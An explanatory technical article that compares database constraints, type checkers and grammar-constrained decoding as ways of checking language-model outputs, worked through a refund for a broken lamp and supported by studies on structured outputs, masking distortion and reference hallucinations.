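# What database constraints and type systems can teach about constraining AI outputs

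## How a database, a compiler and a language model each treat a bad value

A constraint is a rule, stated in advance, that every stored record or accepted output must satisfy. A database automatically rejects a row that breaks a declared rule, such as a price below zero. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, likewise rejects code that uses a value in a way its type does not allow. A language model has no comparable step. It generates text by repeatedly sampling from a probability distribution, and it produces wrong numbers the same way it produces right ones.

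A reader can ignore a model's mistake in a chat, but the same kind of mistake can cause a wrong payment once a company connects the model to its payment software. Developers can check a model's output with the methods that databases and compilers use, but they need to know exactly what each check guarantees.

### A refund for a broken lamp

One small case is enough to compare the mechanisms. An online shop has an order, number 1043, from customer 17: two lamps at 40 euros each, 80 euros in all. The lamps came late, and the shop has already refunded 30 euros for that. Now the customer writes that one lamp arrived broken. The AI system that handles the shop's messages must write a refund record, and the right one is 40 euros on order 1043. It might instead write one of these:

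| Record | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "forty" on order 1043 | Text stands where a number belongs. |
| 40 euros on order 1034 | Two digits have changed places. |
| 80 euros on order 1043 | With the earlier 30, refunds come to 110 euros on an order worth 80. |
| 50 euros on order 1043 | The order has 50 euros left to refund, but a lamp costs 40. |
| 40 euros on order 1043, when no lamp was broken | The customer's complaint is false. |

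In the case of the false complaint, the wrong record matches the right one character for character.

### Tables, keys and constraints

Most business records are stored in relational databases, whose design goes back to *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970), a paper from IBM. The paper treats stored data as mathematical relations, which are sets of tuples where each position takes its value from a fixed set. In practice, a relation is a table. Each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. A primary key is a column, or a combination of columns, whose value identifies a single row, as the order number 1043 identifies one order.

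In SQL, the standard language for such databases, the shop might declare its tables like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders (
    order_no     integer PRIMARY KEY,
    customer_no  integer NOT NULL,
    total        numeric NOT NULL CHECK (total > 0)
);

CREATE TABLE refunds (
    refund_no    integer PRIMARY KEY,
    message_no   integer NOT NULL UNIQUE,
    order_no     integer NOT NULL REFERENCES orders (order_no),
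    amount       numeric NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0)
);
```

A column's type is itself a constraint, so a numeric column cannot hold the word "forty". *Constraints*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, points out that types are a coarse filter, since no standard type accepts only positive numbers. A CHECK constraint fills that gap with a predicate, a condition that is true or false of a given value. NOT NULL forbids a missing value, which SQL marks as "null". UNIQUE forbids two rows with the same value, which here prevents the shop from paying twice on the same customer message. REFERENCES declares a foreign key, which here requires the order number in a refund to match an existing order. If a row breaks any of these rules, the database returns an error and does not store the row.

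A CHECK constraint passes when its condition is true or null. Comparing a missing amount with zero gives null, so a refund with no amount would pass the check "amount > 0" unless the column is also declared NOT NULL.

These declarations stop "forty", and they stop order 1034 only if the shop has no order with that number. They do not stop 80 euros, because the rule that refunds on an order may not exceed its total depends on the order's total and the earlier refund, which are in other rows. PostgreSQL does not support CHECK conditions that look beyond the row being checked. It evaluates the condition only when someone inserts or changes that row, so a later change elsewhere could make the condition false without the database detecting it. *You Need More Constraints*, an essay on database design, ranks rules by how hard they are to enforce. Rules about one value, or about several values in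 one row, are easy. Rules that compare a row before and after a change need triggers, small procedures that the database runs at each update. Rules that span several tables, as the refund rule does, are very hard to enforce in SQL, and the essay leaves them to the application's code.

Even a complete set of rules would check only the stored data. Codd called a database consistent when its current contents satisfy the stated constraints, however those contents came about. In his example, a supplier serves a department exactly when it supplies some project assigned to that department. If a user enters supplier 2 for department 5 and no such project is on file, the entry may be wrong, or the user may not have entered the project yet. The system normally cannot tell which without asking someone. The false complaint about the lamp is worse because a refund of 40 euros breaks no rule, so the system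 has no reason to ask. Similarly, a pattern can reject absurd email addresses, but according to a footnote in *You Need More Constraints*, the only real way to validate an address is to send a message to it.

### What a compiler checks

In programming, a type is a set of values together with the operations allowed on them; a primer in Communications of the ACM gives the example of the integers with addition and multiplication. A type checker is a program that works out a type for each expression in source code and, by fixed rules, rejects code in which an operation doesn't fit the types of its values. *A Primer on Type Systems* (2026), a university course text, gives the example of dividing by a piece of text, which is an error in both Swift and Python. Swift's compiler reports the error before the program runs. Python checks types during execution, so the error appears only when the faulty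 line runs, which may be months later, while a customer is using the program.

Static typing checks a program before it runs and generally keeps a faulty one from running at all, according to OpenDSA's *Complete Catalog*, an online textbook. Unlike the database, which checks a particular value, the type checker has to produce a result that holds for every run of the program, whatever values turn up. It does this by using very little information about each value. If the shop's code defines a function that takes an order number and an amount, both numbers, the checker rejects a call with "forty" and accepts calls with 40, 50 or 80. Ordinary type systems do not even rule out division by zero.

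The checker also rejects some harmless programs. Most static checkers will reject a program that contains a line dividing by a piece of text, even if that line is in a branch that never runs, because in general they cannot prove that the branch never runs.

### How a language model writes a record

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special stop token or the text reaches a maximum length (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation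 for Strategy Research*, 2026). The length limit can cut a record off in the middle.

The probabilities come from raw scores, one per token. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the temperature *T* is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose that the next token is the refund amount, that only three candidates matter, and that the model scores "40" at 3, "80" at 1 and "50" at 0. (The scores are invented.) At *T* = 1 the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so roughly one refund in nine would be for 80 euros. At *T* = 0.5 the right amount rises to 98%. As *T* approaches zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, which makes the output repeatable. It does not make it right: had the model scored "80" highest, it would write 80 every time.

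Sampling from the full distribution occasionally picks a very unlikely token, because there are so many of them, and this can derail the text that follows. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to sample only from the *k* most probable tokens, or from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Both methods select by probability, so a wrong amount can still get through if it is probable enough.

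One might hope that training on correct text alone would cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that in general it would not. They divide plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and compare two tasks. One is to generate valid text. The other is to judge whether a given text is valid, on an even mix of valid examples and random errors. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The two error rates are then linked:

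$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

In this formula, err is the share of generated texts that are errors, err with the subscript "judge" is the share of wrong judgements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. When errors far outnumber valid texts, as wrong birthdays outnumber right ones, the two subtracted terms are small, and a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must also state wrong ones. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

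Errors are avoidable under the theorem, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, and later training can reduce them. The birthday case also doesn't match the refund exactly, because the order number is in the model's input and the model only has to copy it. But models also make mistakes about text in their input. In ten trials that the same paper reports, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

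### Structured outputs, tool calls and agents

Software that acts on a model's reply needs it in a predictable form. A structured output is a reply that follows a schema, which declares the fields in a record and the kind of value each may hold. It usually comes as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the feature, reported that the company's new model matched complex schemas in 100% of its tests, compared with under 40% for an older GPT-4 model.

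That figure measures only the form of the output. The announcement's own example asks for the solution of 8x + 31 = 2, and its schema requires a list of steps and a final answer, which can be any string. The correct solution, x = −29/8, fits the schema, but so does x = 5. A schema can even lead a model to invent a value, because a required field must be filled even when the input doesn't supply one. If customer 17 had mentioned no order number, the model would still have had to put something in that field. *Structured outputs*, documentation from the vendor SubQ, advises developers to define a fallback for such cases and to validate the record again after parsing.

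A tool call is a structured output that names a function and gives its arguments, for example "create a refund" with order 1043 and amount 40. The surrounding software then runs the function. *OpenAI structured outputs* notes that OpenAI's models can send the user an ordinary sentence along with the call. The schema covers only the arguments, so it doesn't prevent a call for a 40-euro refund next to a sentence promising 80.

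An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The software executes each tool call, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next step, until the task is done. The shop's agent would look up the order, read the earlier refunds and then write the new record. The model samples each step from a distribution, and a figure misread in the second step carries over into the third.

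### Sound and complete checkers

If a model's output carries no guarantee, a separate checker has to supply one. A checker is sound for a property if everything it accepts has the property, and complete if it accepts everything that has the property. If *D* is the set of outputs with the property and *P* is the set the checker accepts, soundness means *P* ⊆ *D* and completeness means *D* ⊆ *P*.

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argues in *Soundness and Completeness* that "sound" and "complete" have no meaning until someone specifies the property in question. He gives the example of a bank that blocks an honest card payment made abroad. The bank wants to stop fraud, so for it the filter is incomplete because it rejected a good case. The same filter is unsound for the customer, who expects the card to work as long as there is credit.

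A checker that tests only whether the refund amount is a number is both sound and complete for the property "the amount is a number". For the property "this is the refund the customer is owed", it is complete, because it passes the right record in the lamp example, but unsound, because it also passes four of the five wrong ones. Meyer measures the degree of soundness as the share of passed cases that are desirable, which here is one fifth. A checker that rejects every refund above 20 euros is sound for the property "this refund keeps the order's refunds within its total", because 30 and 20 make only 50, but it is incomplete, because it rejects the 40 euros that the shop owes.

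It is easy to make a checker either sound or complete, since one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For most interesting properties of a program's behaviour, Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is sound, complete and always gives an answer. Meyer would rather give up some completeness than soundness, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed error, but he adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises many false alarms. A refund record is much simpler than a program, and a checker can always decide whether 40 is at most 50. It can't tell that the complaint is false, because the lamp's condition is not in the record.

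### Before, during and after generation

Before generation, ordinary software can limit the data given to a language model, for example to only customer 17's orders. During generation, software can block each token that would break a grammar or a schema, but it can't yet check a rule that depends on a later field, because only the beginning of the record exists.

After generation, the checker can compare the whole record with the database to see whether order 1043 exists, whether it belongs to customer 17, and whether 40 euros plus the earlier 30 stays within 80. A failure at this stage requires another attempt or a member of staff's time. With an agent, the check must also come before the action takes effect. One way to arrange that is a database transaction, which makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. When a language model has written the code, a type checker also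 belongs to this stage, because it runs after the model has finished writing and before the program runs.

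## Schemas and grammars: blocking invalid tokens during generation

In constrained decoding, software works out before each token which tokens could still lead to a valid record, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The word "forty" then never appears in an amount field, so no later check has to reject it.

### From schema to mask

The software first compiles the schema into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between states. Suppose the shop's schema asks for an order number and then an amount, which must be a whole number of euros with at most three digits. Once the model has written the amount's field name and the colon, the automaton is in a state that accepts only the digits 1 to 9. That state doesn't accept a quotation mark, so the model can't start a text string there. After one digit, the next character can be another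 digit or the closing brace.

Language models write tokens, though, and a token such as "40" covers two characters. The engine therefore runs every token in the vocabulary through the automaton from each state and records in a table which ones the automaton can read to the end. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formulation to Willard and Louf, whose 2023 work led to the open-source library Outlines. With the table, finding the allowed tokens takes roughly constant time per step.

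A finite automaton cannot match brackets that nest to any depth, as they can in JSON. That takes a context-free grammar, whose rules may refer to themselves, and an automaton with a stack to track which brackets are still open. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes how to convert JSON schemas to such grammars. An object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, one per field, and a variable-length list becomes a rule that can repeat itself.

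Generation then repeats the same steps for each token:

1. The model assigns a probability $p(t \mid h)$ to every token *t*, given the text so far, *h*.
2. The engine looks up $A(h)$, the set of tokens after which a valid record is still possible.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The software draws a token from the new distribution, and the automaton moves to its next state.

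As a formula, the new probability is

$$q(t \mid h) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t \mid h)}{\alpha(h)} & \text{if } t \in A(h) \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where} \quad \alpha(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} p(a \mid h)$$

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call α, the probability that the model would have picked an allowed token anyway, the feasible mass. If α is 1, the mask changes nothing. If α is 0.01, every allowed token becomes a hundred times more probable. They measure the distortion at one step as log(1/α), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of *q* from *p*. Early in a JSON record, α can be close to zero, because a model that would otherwise start with "The answer is" has to start with a brace.

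### What the engines support

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main open-source engines. Outlines and lm-format-enforcer use finite automata. Microsoft's Guidance mixes constrained text with loops and conditions. XGrammar uses a stack, so it can handle full context-free grammars. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, includes it. An engine can take one to five seconds to compile a complex schema, but it compiles each schema only once. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own engines behind their APIs.

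These systems support only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for declaring what a JSON record may contain. According to Anthropic's documentation, its structured outputs support basic types, fixed lists of permitted values, alternatives and common formats such as dates, but not minimum and maximum values, limits on string length or recursive schemas. The shop can therefore require a whole number, but it can't directly require that the number be at most 50. OpenAI's guide to the same feature describes support for "much of JSON Schema" and includes a recursive schema among its examples.

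Open engines also fail on some schemas. In *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning text into JSON, XGrammar inside vLLM could not compile 53 of 851 test schemas, which used keywords for string formats, multiples of a number, or lists without repeated items. Repeated items are hard for any grammar to rule out, because a grammar can track how deeply brackets nest but not which items a list already contains. *DConstrain* (2026) is an engine for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text instead of writing strictly from left to right. It failed on 18.6% of its test schemas. In 3.1% of them, the schema required exactly one of several alternatives to match, and the engine could not prove that the alternatives excluded each other. Another 4.8% exceeded its limits on time, memory or size.

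Both vendors warn that output may not match even a supported schema if the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches the length limit. Anthropic adds that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. Ted Sanders of OpenAI describes a rarer failure in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI structured outputs*, where a confused model can get stuck in a loop, printing output that is technically valid.

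### When the mask removes the likeliest answer

Suppose the shop asks a model for a verdict on a refund claim, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 60%, "approve" 25% and "deny" 15%. If the schema permits only "approve" and "deny", the feasible mass is 40%. Dividing by it raises "approve" to 62.5% and "deny" to 37.5%. The shop's software always receives a valid verdict, with no sign that the model's most likely answer was "unknown".

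Adding "unknown" to the list helps, but small models may still abstain too rarely. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, a user's question and ten candidate tools, running every item in English and in Korean. On half of the items no tool fitted, and the right reply was "None", which both the prompt and the grammar allowed. Compared with free generation, constraining the output with the grammar clearly lowered the share of correct abstentions in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly raised it in none. When a tool did fit, the same constraint improved the choice of tool.

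The mask did not cause all of this, because a grammar also determines where the answer ends. Lee therefore added a condition in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5, mostly by turning unreadable replies into readable ones. Comparing only free and constrained generation would have shown a half-point loss and hidden both effects.

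### When the mask favours the wrong beginning

A mask tests whether a valid completion exists, however improbable that completion may be. Suppose that the refund record has a field for the reason, and that the schema permits only "late" and "broken". The lamp is broken. With a probability of 90% the model starts with the token "la", which it would nearly always continue as "lamp broken". Only 1% of the time would it continue as "late". With the remaining 10% it writes "broken" straight away. (These numbers are invented too.)

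The mask allows "la" because "late" begins with it. The only valid continuation is then "te", so the mask removes the tokens that hold the other 99% of the probability. As a result, the software stores "late" 90% of the time. Without the mask, the model would produce "late" with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "broken" with a probability of 0.1, so "broken" accounts for 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%, of the probability of valid outputs.

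Reddy and colleagues give the general rule. For a valid output *z* with *T* tokens,

$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\alpha_1 \cdot \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T}$$

where each α is the feasible mass at one step along that output. For "late" the product is 1 × 0.01, so its probability rises a hundredfold. For "broken" it is 1, so its probability stays put. Masking thus gives the largest boost to the outputs that needed the most correction on the way.

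One way to get the 92% is to let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and try again. Here that takes about nine attempts on average, and far more when valid outputs are rarer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes several methods that approximate the same distribution with less computation, for example by keeping several partial texts and reweighting them as they grow.

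### Whether constraints make answers worse

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that strict formats made models reason worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the loss at 10–30% and names one cause: a schema can make the model answer before it has finished reasoning. This can happen by accident. Anthropic's API writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation comes after a required answer even if the schema lists the explanation first.

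*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema, using three small models (under 2 billion parameters) on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. One model, SmolLM2, improved under the constraint because it had done so badly without it.

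Ray's calendar test is closer to the refund agent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right with the prompt alone and 48.0% with an enforced schema, although every entry was valid in both cases. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting length, such as when the model wrote 180 minutes for a request for 30 minutes with Leo.

Reddy and colleagues blame the mask and propose draft-conditioned decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the structured record with the draft in its input. Since the draft already contains the answer, the tokens that the schema requires become more probable and the mask has less to correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.4% to 95.2%, compared with ordinary constrained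 decoding. To separate the effect of the mask from that of the format instructions, they also tested six models on harder maths problems. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and switching on the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found nearly the reverse. Across six open models, three reasoning tests and four formats, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. For three newer closed models, asking for JSON barely lowered scores. Enforcing a format other than JSON could still lower them sharply. GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points when OpenAI's API enforced an XML format.

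### The October 2026 reply

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, answer the critics with a theorem. Take a prompt *x* and a piece of reasoning *R* that the model has already written, and let *Y*\* be the right answer. If the constraint allows *Y*\*, then

$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\alpha_1 \cdot \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T} \;\geq\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

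The α's are now the feasible masses at each step of the right answer. None of them exceeds 1, so dividing by them can't make the right answer less probable. If the mask removes probability at any step, the right answer becomes more probable.

The theorem assumes that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and that the schema permits the right answer. A right answer in the wrong format also counts as wrong. In tests on eleven open models under these matched conditions, constrained decoding did at least as well as free decoding. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most of the reported loss comes from differences in prompts and output formats. They also saw the older effect, in which several models did worse when reasoning inside a JSON field than in plain text.

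These assumptions account for much of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues' example schema has a single field, for the answer, so the mask prevents the model from working through the problem before it writes the JSON, which it can do when unmasked. Their comparison therefore changes the reasoning as well as the mask, and the theorem does not cover it.

Ray's calendar result is harder to explain. Every entry was already valid without enforcement, so a mask that accepted the same texts would have removed nothing. One possible cause is that the engine's grammar was stricter than the schema, for instance about spacing or field order. Ray treats the loss as a property of the whole setup, and found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed between two serving engines.

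The theorem also holds for the broken lamp, where "broken" has the same probability with the mask as without it. What changes is the rest:

| Method | "broken" (right) | "late" (valid but wrong) | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, one attempt | 10% | 0.9% | 89.1% |
| Mask | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| No mask, retry until valid | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The mask turns failures that software can detect into failures that it can't. This harms the shop, because an invalid record requires another attempt, while a valid but wrong one can lose the shop money. Counting all failures equally hides this harm. The theorem gives no protection for the refund verdict when "unknown" is the right answer, because the schema forbids that answer.

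In practice, it is safest to let the model reason first and apply the mask only to the final record. When a model writes out its thinking before it answers, Anthropic's API already exempts that thinking from the grammar.

Tests of more capable models gave similar results. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to solve hard maths problems inside a detailed JSON structure, mostly through the prompt and without a mask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7%, against 89.3% in free text. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its longer answers ran into the token limit. When Haiku could reason in prose first and convert the result afterwards, it recovered about 80% of the loss. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, a difference of seven problems. A strong model can therefore follow a format with little or no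 loss of accuracy on most tasks, but still lose some accuracy on problems near the limit of its ability.

### Valid records with wrong values

A refund agent mostly copies facts out of messages and documents, which needs less reasoning than competition maths. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 models on this kind of work. Each task gives the model a source text, a question and a JSON schema. The benchmark has 5,000 tasks on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on recorded meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as text, so the test measures extraction, not vision or hearing. The main score, value accuracy, is the share of values that exactly match the reference answer. A record that breaks the schema scores zero.

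On the Wikipedia passages, the median model followed the schema 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 99.97% of the time. Compliance was lower on the other sources, although most models stayed above 80% even on meetings. The values were much worse:

| Source | Best value accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 |
| Scanned documents | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

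GPT-5.4 got every value right in fewer than half of its text records. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, but a model wrote "25 to 35", an error no schema validator would detect.

In the main runs, the models saw the schema only in the prompt. For three models, Singh and colleagues also enforced it on the meeting transcripts by masking invalid tokens. Value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points, so masking had little effect on value errors. *STAGE* reports a similar pattern for a small Qwen3 model. Enforcement raised a structure score from 92.1% to 95.2%, while value accuracy fell from 69.1% to 66.9%.

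The scores probably understate what current models can do. Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models tested. The scoring is also harsh, giving no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", or for the right items in a different order. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, sells a competing extraction model and included it in the ranking, but that model came sixth overall and led on none of the three sources. The gap between form and content appears in all 21 models.

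### Schemas that leave fewer wrong values to write

A mask can still prevent a wrong value if the schema makes that value impossible to write. In 1981 Ronald Fagin of IBM defined the ideal case for databases, which he called domain-key normal form. A table is in this form if every constraint on it follows from the permitted values of each column (its domains) and from its keys. A database can check both kinds of rule when a row arrives, and a row that passes breaks no other declared rule. Not every table can reach this form, but designers can often get closer to it by removing columns.

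Suppose the refund record holds an item, a quantity, a price and an amount. The amount must equal the quantity times the price, but this rule doesn't follow from the domains or keys. A record that refunds 50 euros for one 40-euro lamp therefore passes both the domain and key checks. If the shop removes the price and amount fields, the model writes only the item and quantity. Ordinary software then looks up the price and calculates the amount, so the model can't write an amount that breaks the rule.

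The shop can go further by building a new schema for each message. Its software looks up customer 17's orders and permits only those order numbers, which is stricter than the foreign key on the refunds table. It permits only the items on the order, and only a quantity of 1 for the lamp, since the remaining 50 euros do not cover two. This works even on an API that doesn't support maximum values, because the schema can list the few permitted numbers instead. The model can no longer write "forty", 80 euros or 50 euros. It can't write order 1034 either, unless that order also belongs to customer 17, but the false complaint still passes.

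Experiments suggest that narrower schemas help in other cases too. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared three settings on 100 requests for JSON records. A grammar built from each request's own schema beat a general JSON grammar, which beat no grammar. Nguyen and colleagues found larger and steadier gains from rules about the answer itself than from rules about its format. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the rule required an answer of exactly four letters. By their theorem, the right answer becomes more probable as the mask removes more wrong continuations along its path, which explains the gain.

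The same theorem holds only if the right answer is among the permitted ones, and a narrow schema can exclude it. The shop's 30 euro refund for late delivery was not the price of any item, so the narrow schema could not have expressed it. The shop would have to add one kind of record for late deliveries and another for passing a case to staff. The staff record should have no item or quantity field, so that the model can't pass on a case and grant a refund in the same record. The permitted values also go out of date. If a colleague refunds 20 euros on order 1043 while the model is writing, only 30 euros remain, so even a quantity of 1 is too many.

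## Foreign keys: checking that what an output refers to exists

A schema built for each message can be out of date by the time the record arrives. The foreign key on the refunds table checks the order number against the current orders table when the shop stores the refund, and it prevents later changes from leaving the refund with an order number that doesn't exist.

### Insert, update and delete

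The database runs this check whenever software inserts a refund or changes the order number on a stored one. The rule could also break from the other side, if someone deleted an order that already has a refund. PostgreSQL lets the designer choose what happens then:

| Setting | Effect when someone deletes an order that has a refund |
|---|---|
| RESTRICT | The database refuses the deletion at once. |
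| NO ACTION (the default) | The database returns an error if the refund still lacks an order when the check runs, which can be later in the transaction. |
| CASCADE | The database deletes the refund too. |
| SET NULL | The database keeps the refund and empties its order number. |

The shop should choose RESTRICT for deletions, since CASCADE would erase the record of money it has paid out. SET NULL would fail, because every row in the refunds table must have an order number. CASCADE is useful when an order number changes, though, because it copies the new number into the refunds.

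This check depends on an authoritative table. In the shop, an order exists because the checkout software wrote a row in the orders table, so if the row is missing, the order doesn't exist. An index of scholarly papers isn't authoritative in this way. If a paper is missing from it, the paper may not exist, or the index may be incomplete.

Some systems accept a foreign key without enforcing it. Databricks, a platform for storing and analysing large amounts of data, enforces NOT NULL and CHECK but documents its primary and foreign keys as "informational only". It would store a refund on order 9999 even if no such order existed. The declared key still shows people how the tables relate, and Databricks can use it to speed up queries, but a query that relies on the key could return a wrong total if the data violates it.

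An instruction in a prompt likewise declares a foreign key without enforcing it. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which documents AI search systems cite, the prompt instructed the model to use only the source IDs that its search tool had returned. To enforce this, software has to compare each ID in the answer with the IDs the tool returned.

### An order that belongs to someone else

Suppose that the model writes order 1034 instead of 1043, and that order 1034 exists but belongs to customer 52. The plain foreign key accepts the refund. A composite key, which covers several columns together, rejects it:

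```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD UNIQUE (order_no, customer_no);

CREATE TABLE refunds (
    -- refund_no, message_no and amount as before
    order_no     integer NOT NULL,
    customer_no  integer NOT NULL,
    FOREIGN KEY (order_no, customer_no)
        REFERENCES orders (order_no, customer_no)
);
```

Every pair of order and customer in the refunds table must now also occur in the orders table, and the pair (1034, 17) does not. The UNIQUE line is needed because PostgreSQL accepts a foreign key only if a uniqueness rule covers exactly the referenced columns, even though the order number alone already identifies an order.

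The customer number has to come from the shop's login system, because if the model wrote both numbers, it could write 1034 together with 52 and pass the check. Neither column may be null, because by default PostgreSQL skips the check when any column of the key is null.

Customer 17 may also have bought a chair on order 1051, and a refund on that order passes both keys:

| Order number in the refund | Plain key | Composite key |
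|---|---|---|
| 9999, which does not exist | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1034, which belongs to customer 52 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1051, customer 17's chair | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1043, the right order | Accepts | Accepts |

The shop could add the item to the key. A lamp refund on order 1051 would then fail because that order has no lamp. But if the customer had bought the same lamp on both orders, the key would still accept a refund on the wrong order.

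### Looking up what a model has written

Much of what models write refers to something outside the text, and for each kind of reference there is some table to check it against:

| Reference | Table | Who can add an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | The shop's orders table | The shop's checkout software |
| Tool name | The list of tools that the agent may call | The developer |
| Software package | A public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript | Almost anyone |
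| Court case | Court records and case-law databases | Courts and legal publishers |
| Scholarly reference | Indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex | Publishers, and software that collects references |
| Quotation | The text of the quoted document | Its author |

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to look up each reference after the model has written it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) does this for web addresses by requesting each cited page and, if it doesn't load, searching the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An address that fails both checks probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages. Across ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses failed both checks.

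Other addresses had existed but had since gone offline. These made up 6.6% of the addresses OpenAI's research agent gave, compared with 3.5% that were probably invented. The web has no equivalent of RESTRICT, so a link can break after it passes the check.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models the lookup as a tool so the models could replace bad links before answering. The share of links that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked automated requests or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Software that removes flagged links would not depend on the model to act on the tool's results.

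### Lists, prefix trees and pointers

Software can also apply the check during generation by masking every token that doesn't continue a known entry. It arranges the entries in a prefix tree, where entries that begin alike share a branch. If the only orders are 1043 and 1051, the branch "10" splits into "43" and "51", so the model can write only those two numbers.

This rules out invented entries, but the mask can still force a wrong choice, as it did with "late" for the broken lamp. Suppose a model starts to cite a non-existent paper whose title begins "A Relational Model of". If Codd's 1970 paper is the only entry with that beginning, the model has to complete Codd's title. Looking up the finished title afterwards would instead have found no match and exposed the guess. The tree therefore needs a "none of these" entry. It suits short lists that the developer controls, such as tool names.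 Package registries are far larger, with about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*), and any copy of those lists soon goes out of date.

To quote a source, a model can write a pointer to the passage instead of the words. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Citations API works this way, returning references to character positions in the supplied documents. Software can copy the passage from those positions, so the quotation is exact even if the model would have misremembered it. If the model writes out the quotation itself, software can search the source for the same text to check that the quotation is exact.

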